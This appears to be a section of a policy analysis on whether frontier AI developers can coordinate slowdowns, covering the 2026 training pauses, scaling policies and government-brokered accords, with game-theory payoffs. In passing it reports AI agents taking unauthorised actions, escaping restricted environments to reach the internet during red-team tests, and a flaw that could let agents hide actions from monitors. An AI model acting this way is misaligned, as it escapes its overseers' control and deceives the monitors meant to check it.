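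When an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause in March 2023, they had no way to verify a pause, and none had offered to join one if the others did. Felstead thinks none paused because none could be confident the rest would follow. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated the company that became xAI.

In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI may have been doing roughly what the signatories wanted for a while, but for its own reasons. Anyone who judged only by its conduct might have mistaken this for compliance. Outsiders also had trouble interpreting Anthropic's 2026 announcement that it was delaying a training run, because they had never seen the original date.

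### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to pause training if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. The policy had some effect. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. But Anthropic wrote and ran the tests itself, and it could change the policy.

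In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new policy as a set of more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The two-firm game predicts this reasoning, since a firm in the game that holds back alone earns nothing. When it withdrew the pledge, Anthropic had not publicly reached the point where it would have had to stop training at great expense, so it did not break its promise.

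The replacement depends on Anthropic's lead. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the new policy as requiring the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk or has used up its lead. In the scenario, Anthropic is two months ahead and loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day, or about $120 billion if the delay lasted the whole two months, so its staff look for the cheapest fix. These figures are invented, but a company in that position would be tempted to decide that its lead was gone.

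In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader also waits for its rival, but both hold to the safe speed once they are level. Anthropic's policy instead allows the company to race again at that point. Anthropic would therefore give up its lead without giving its rivals any reason to slow down.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing dangerous models and guarding against their risks, to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the chance of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote to its own policy in October 2024. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that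 it might not adopt some of its own measures unless other developers adopted similar ones.

These clauses resemble the threat that sustains restraint in the two-firm game, because a careless firm would have to compete with rivals that had become less careful too. The duty to announce an adjustment makes that threat visible. But the clauses are weak deterrents, because no neutral party decides which systems are high-risk or which safeguards are comparable. If every firm had such a clause, the least careful developer would roughly set the standard for all the others. The clauses also let a firm take fewer precautions when its rivals do, without obliging it to take more when they take more. Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did was unusual because it linked rivals' restraint to greater restraint of its own.

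### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The laboratories cooperate most easily when they have to give up little. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models or safeguards, threats from people who misuse AI, and worrying capabilities.

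A firm has its own reasons to share much of this information. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a firm that warns its rivals can expect useful warnings in return. It loses no sales by sharing and can keep training as fast as it likes. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the members share, because a warning about an unrepaired weakness has to stay confidential. The forum gives rivals a channel for sensitive information, which any restraint agreement would need. But members would be much more reluctant to report a new capability if the report obliged them to stop work.

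### The pauses of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work that mattered to their businesses on at least five occasions.

| Company and date of news | What it held back | Reason given | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Security after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
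| Anthropic, 31 August | Some training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in July | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, late September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | Planned October release shelved |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard, without an incident | At least six weeks |

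Altman said the July attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. Anthropic paused some of its training within weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's two incidents involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. The company stopped using its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn by trial and error, and moved some teams to other work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, and says of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

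OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause but did not say so publicly until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the faults, cut off internet access and decided for itself that it could resume training. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had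 not verified the repairs by 22 October.

The late announcement shows why a pause of this kind would work poorly in an agreement. A rival that had promised to stop training for as long as OpenAI did, and that relied on OpenAI's public statements, would have waited to resume training until 22 days after OpenAI had resumed, a delay twice as long as the pause itself.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test rather than an accident. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Giving up a planned product is a more visible sacrifice than delaying a training run, but OpenAI could still study the model internally, so the decision did not necessarily slow its research.

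### Anthropic's steps in November

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November differs from the earlier pauses because no accident prompted it. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that not even a credible concern about an accident had led to the delay. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment.

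UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to teams for alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were moving too. The company began training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and repaired over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The reassignments may restrain Anthropic more than the six weeks do, because they shift effort from capabilities to safety for as long as the staff stay in their new posts.

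Other parts of the package are less firm. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that he does not say whether anyone will check the 14-day wait before a new model helps with capabilities research, or publish a log. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay, since Amodei had announced it so publicly.

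A six-week pause would not return Anthropic to its former speed either. The Associated Press reports that METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that held for all its work, Anthropic would achieve as much in the remaining 46 weeks of a year as it used to achieve in 92 weeks.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that the stock was joining a set of global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the essay caused. The more serious drawback is a lost lead. Amodei said in October that holding back Mythos earlier in the year had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

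### Why a firm may pause without a bargain

The pauses show that a firm can stop, at least briefly, despite competition. But a firm can have good reasons to stop that don't depend on how its rivals will respond.

Suppose a firm in the two-firm game has a fault that makes racing cost it an extra 5 a period in lawsuits, lost customers and emergency work until it is repaired. Against a racing rival, the firm would earn 4 − 5 = −1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It would stop racing regardless of what its rival did, repair the fault, and resume once racing was worth 4 again. OpenAI's September pause fits this pattern closely. The company had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents over the year, so it had plenty of self-interested reasons to contain them.

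Under a working agreement, a firm that could safely and profitably continue would hold back because its rivals were doing so, and the rivals would respond if it stopped holding back. None of the five cases fits this description. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. It may not have known of the pause, and in any case it had promised OpenAI nothing. Anthropic's November delay comes closest, since the company could apparently have gone ahead, but the delay did not depend on any rival's conduct. Rivals could have read about it in the share prospectus of 26 October, but none announced a matching delay in the five weeks before the essay.

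A firm that considers itself the most careful also has a reason to keep its delays short. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with rough numbers for a company that thinks the arrival of very powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if the company gets there first and 60 per cent if anyone else does. By its own estimate, dropping out alone would double the chance of a bad outcome, from 20 to 40 per cent. Such a company might delay for six weeks if it had a lead of a few months, but it would not give up the whole lead unless its rivals slowed down too.

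### Whether rivals could match one another step by step

Amodei thinks one firm's example can influence the others, and he calls this a "Race to the Top." His November essay describes how this works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

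Some evidence supports the theory. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind published its own framework five months later. In 2026, Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators, and Microsoft and Anthropic responded to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures with their own. No firm had to give another an assurance, so this kind of coordination would also carry the least risk under antitrust law.

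The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar method for the Cold War in "An Alternative to War or Surrender" (1962). One side would announce a small concession, carry it out, and go further only if the other side reciprocated. In June 1963, President Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests.

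The two-firm game shows why a first step can be worth the risk. Suppose both firms are racing, and one of them restrains a tenth of its activity. If payoffs change in proportion, it earns 3.6 instead of 4 while its rival keeps racing. If the rival matches it from the next period onwards, each earns 4.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later gains are worth

0.6 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 5.4.

The step is worth taking if there is at least a 0.4/5.4, or about 7 per cent, chance that the rival will match it, provided that the firm gives up after one period without a response. With a discount factor of 0.6, the chance has to be at least 44 per cent. The required chance is the same for a larger step, but the firm loses more if the rival ignores it, so it makes sense to start small.

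AI developers have so far matched only their rivals' easier steps, such as publishing a framework or a loss curve. No firm has announced a pause in training to match a rival's. Evaluators also got less access than promised, as Mowshowitz complains. His other reason for doubting the Race to the Top is that Anthropic's effort to stay in front, where it thinks it can do more to raise other developers' standards, encourages its rivals to race as well.

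Firms can also copy one another in weakening their commitments. By February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written into their policies that their actions might depend on how careful or how advanced their rivals were. Each firm may have had good reasons, but a firm that wanted to relax its own commitments could cite any of the three policies as justification.

The bigger obstacle is that rivals can match only the steps they can see. Kennedy's offer worked partly because other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. But a country could still prepare for tests in secret. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it must have prepared during the moratorium. A training run is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion,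 so a developer could secretly resume training itself, not just prepare for it, and gain a lead over its rivals.

Matching step by step also takes time, and the firms may not have much. Pachocki believes AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Anthropic will decide in January whether to begin its postponed training run. If OpenAI or Google delayed a run by a similar period, and both firms let evaluators confirm the original and new dates, it would be the first time one frontier developer had answered another's pause with an equally costly one.

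## How voluntary agreements brokered by governments compare

No frontier developer has yet matched a rival's pause. But several times since 2023, governments have persuaded rival developers to make the same safety promises on the same day. No law enforces the promises made in these *government-brokered arrangements*. The arrangements have attracted companies that would probably refuse a private agreement, but none limits how fast anyone develops AI.

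### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at President Biden's White House. Among other things, they promised to test new models for dangers before release, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The promises covered only models more powerful than the best at the time, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

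The companies had promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, and within days, on 26 July, four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum. Compliance with the other promises is harder to judge. In "Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 52 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well has good reason not to describe how, so a zero may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. A rival deciding whether to match the promise could not have told which it was.

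The British and South Korean governments obtained a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed at the time, and four more signed later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that set out when a model's risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that level. This promise comes closer to a restraint agreement than anything else governments have brokered, because it could in principle require a company to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds, and its promise does not depend on what the others do.

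The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR counted twelve published frameworks in "Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies" (2025), so eight of the 20 signatories had none. In "Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks" (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. These scores measure the quality of the written plans, and a company might behave better or worse than its plan.

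Companies that appeared to fall short faced criticism but no penalty. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke the same promise in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. The Seoul promise makes no exception for a company whose rivals are racing ahead, whereas Anthropic's new policy allows it to continue once it has used up its lead.

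### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Musk for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Huang for Nvidia, Brockman for OpenAI and Sundar Pichai for Google, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each company promised four layers of control:

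1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and repairs any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

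The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. The signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose who inspects it, the arrangement that worries Karpf.

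The idea apparently came from Zuckerberg, the most prominent American opponent of a coordinated slowdown. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. The accord starts from his view, which Huang shares, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". So each of the six rivals that signed it promised only to be careful with its own models, and none promised to hold back because the others would.

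On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA (2026) gives the White House's wording, which is firmer about some steps than others.

| Date | What each company is to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce how it will put the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

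In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord itself nonbinding. The deadlines are official, but the White House has announced no consequence for missing them.

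Even so, the dates are an improvement on 2023, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will take longer to learn whether the audits are any good. The auditors may start work a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards, and a board committee could review compliance on the day those standards are due. The standards are also internal, so a company could pass its audit by setting them low.

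### What audits can do while the race continues

In the model, Gan finds that the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory can still choose how much computing power to use for capability research and gains as much from speed as it did before signing. Writing the four layers into law would not change this, because each laboratory would still set its own speed.

Audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work. If they led every laboratory to double the share of its computing power used for safety research, from 5 to 10 per cent, the laboratories would respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 59 per cent. But the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 per cent.

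Audits might also make safety research more productive, for instance by showing researchers which methods fail. Gan calculates the risk at several levels of productivity, first with the laboratories keeping their old research share and then with each free to choose a new one.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old research share | Risk once laboratories adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% |
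| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% |
| Twice | 32% | 44% |

In each of the improved cases, the laboratories lose between a quarter and a third of the safety gain by racing harder, but the remaining gain is large. If safety research became twice as productive, the risk would be slightly lower than the 47 per cent that Gan finds for a common rule allowing up to a year's delay. But an auditor who checks whether a company's controls work is unlikely to double the output of its safety researchers, so the last row is better read as a limit on the gain than as a forecast.

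Gan's finding about speed follows almost directly from how the model treats the accord. None of the four layers affects a laboratory's payoff, so they cannot change how fast it wants to go. Real audits might do so if customers and investors saw the results. If bad audits caused by racing cost a firm 2 a period in lost business, the required discount factor in the two-firm game would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, as it did with the insurer's surcharge. This penalty would need neither a court nor a regulator, but as Gan points out, the accord does not require companies to publish what their auditors find.

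### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles convened AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions and published ten principles on 4 December. The principles concern values such as honesty, human accountability and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens, along with "prudence at the frontier". They are not intended to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

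Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) describes some of the more specific limits: humans should make any decision to kill or convict someone, and international agreements should set limits on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks against critical systems. The companies thus wanted governments to negotiate their strictest limits, and accepted no limit on their own research in the meantime. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with national governments, said at the launch that developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress", but did not specify the pace.

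Press accounts differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Freedom Bunker, also citing the BBC, writes that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* also uses the word "agreed", and IT-Online's detailed account of the launch does not mention signatures. The companies therefore probably endorsed the principles without signing them. Royal sources took the companies' help with drafting and attendance at Buckingham Palace as signs of voluntary support.

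Signing the principles would have changed little, since they create no duty to report and no penalty. They may mainly affect what governments do next. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a global AI agreement, which leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027. The king cannot offer the companies a contract or threaten them with a law, but he brought executives from rival firms together twice in three months.

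### Private and brokered arrangements side by side

The first column of the table describes an agreement on speed of the kind that Amodei proposed in September, which no firms have made.

| | Private limit on speed | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | The firms | Biden administration | Britain and South Korea | Trump administration | King Charles and a charity |
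| What is limited | Pace or capability | Nothing; firms promise testing, security and disclosure | Models above each firm's own risk thresholds | Nothing; firms promise controls and audits | Nothing |
| Who checks | Evaluators that every member accepts | Nobody in particular | Anyone who reads the frameworks | Auditor chosen by each firm, and its board | Nobody |
| What a breach costs | Rivals race again | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity and perhaps official displeasure | Bad publicity |
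| Who is left out | Probably Meta and Chinese developers | xAI and Chinese developers | Most Chinese developers | Microsoft, Amazon, smaller and foreign developers | Chinese developers; Meta and SpaceX not named at the launch |
| How members leave | By racing, or when an agreed trigger ends the limit | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure | Nothing to leave |
| Legal cover | None without official action | None | None | None | None |

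Brokered promises lack exit procedures, but they also have less need for them than private agreements do. Under a private limit, each firm holds back because the others do, so one departure releases everyone. In a brokered arrangement, each company's promise is separate. If Meta dismissed its auditor, Google's promise would still stand. One company's failure cannot end the arrangement, but the other companies also have no way to punish it. Brokered promises suit precautions that a firm would accept whatever its rivals did, and are poorly suited to a slowdown, which would put a firm at too great a disadvantage unless its rivals slowed down too.

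Agreements brokered by governments attract broader membership. Zuckerberg declined to support a slowdown, and Musk named no speed limit his company would accept, but both signed the accord. The Seoul commitments included a Chinese developer, whereas Amodei's plan excluded Chinese developers. Governments probably achieved this by asking for less. If every company has to consent, the terms can be no stricter than the least worried company will accept, and in September 2026 the least worried company seems to have written the first draft of the idea.

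The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could give the accord's members the common rules on auditors and testing that the accord lacks. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning the authority, so Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would have to accept rules written by three of their competitors.

In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to clear up confusion over the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the rules were kept private. A government that negotiates only with the leading companies can protect them from competition, as a private agreement among them can, but voters can remove the government.

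### What a government adds without a law

A government can first of all provide an occasion on which every firm commits itself at once. In the two-firm game, restraint and racing can both be stable, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A firm that starts by holding back against a rival that races loses 4, the profit it would have made in the first period by racing. If its rival also holds back, the firm gains

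(12δ − 6)/(1 − δ)

compared with cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9 this gain is 48, so the firm should start with restraint if it sees at least a 4/(4 + 48), or 8 per cent, chance that its rival will too. With a discount factor of 0.6 the gain is only 3, and the chance has to be at least 57 per cent. A joint signing in front of cameras could give firms that confidence when they doubt that the contest will last. But it can do so only for the conduct they sign up to, and no government has yet asked them to sign a limit on speed.

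Governments' second contribution is publicity. A promise made at the White House or a palace is easier to remember than one in a company's own policy document, and politicians who witnessed it have a reason to complain when a company breaks it. Under American consumer law, the FTC may also treat a broken public promise as deception, but this applies equally to promises that companies publish without a government's help.

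A government can also threaten to regulate. In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on the training of very large models. Companies that had promised to test their models could see that the government might otherwise require them to. The nuclear operators' inspections worked for the same reason, since a utility that ignored its peers risked an order from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The threat works only if companies believe that the government will carry it out if they fall short and leave them alone otherwise.

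The Trump administration has left open the possibility of further action, but not of slowing development. On 15 October its AI task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle rapid progress. That period ends in mid-February 2027, two weeks after the accord's last deadline. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the President's science advisers to assess the risks of attacks on computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological threats, and failures of control and accountability. David Sacks, a critic of Anthropic, co-chairs the council that will write the assessment.

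Finally, a government is a customer. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency created Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers that use less power when idle. The next year President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that qualified, and the label soon became common. A government could buy AI models only from companies that kept a restraint agreement. If its business were worth 2 a period to each firm, and a firm that cheated kept the contract for one more period before losing it, restraint would be worth 12, cheating 18, and the race afterwards 4. The required discount factor would fall from 0.5 to

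(18 − 12)/(18 − 4) ≈ 0.43.

Federal contracts are probably too small to have this effect on frontier developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue in little more than a day. A government would have more influence if it also told its contractors which models they could use.

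### When the government wants speed

An administration that opposes slowing down, as President Trump's does, can use each of these powers the other way. If it gave a contract worth 2 a period only to firms that raced, restraint would still be worth 10 in the two-firm game, but cheating would be worth 18 and mutual racing 6. The required discount factor would rise from 0.5 to

(18 − 10)/(18 − 6) ≈ 0.67.

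Something similar happened to Anthropic in February 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was not about the pace of development, but it gave every developer reason to wonder what the government might do to a company that restrained its own development.

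The administration supports some precautions. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives from June 2026 as a shift from leaving companies relatively free towards more caution. One of them lets the government examine leading models for national security risks if their developers agree, according to *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (Associated Press, 2026). Testing and security therefore have official support but pacing does not, so a company can please the White House by hiring an auditor without slowing its development.

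The accord may also have made a stronger agreement less likely. Before 29 September, companies were under pressure to respond to Amodei's proposal for coordinated limits on progress. Afterwards they could point to a document he had signed himself. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) writes that the accord charts a path towards self-regulation and is in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions about frontier AI open. Supporters of pacing have less reason to be pleased, because the question they raised is the one left open. Still, the accord did not stop Anthropic from delaying a training run or calling for a law two months later.

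A new administration may abandon what its predecessor arranged. Trump repealed many of Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office, including the reporting requirement that had followed the 2023 commitments. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the June order but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". Trump could not repeal the commitments themselves, because the companies had made them. In 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still cited White House voluntary commitments as a building block for national policy. But a promise loses much of its force when the government that obtained it no longer asks about it. International arrangements can fade in the same way. When the Seoul frameworks fell due at the Paris summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Vice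 President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

The accord also exposes its signatories to antitrust risk, which White House approval cannot remove. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the companies' regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Official encouragement gives companies immunity only if officials follow a procedure set by Congress, and they have not done so for this accord. If the companies went from discussing audits to discussing training schedules at one of those meetings, the administration that invited them to meet could prosecute them.
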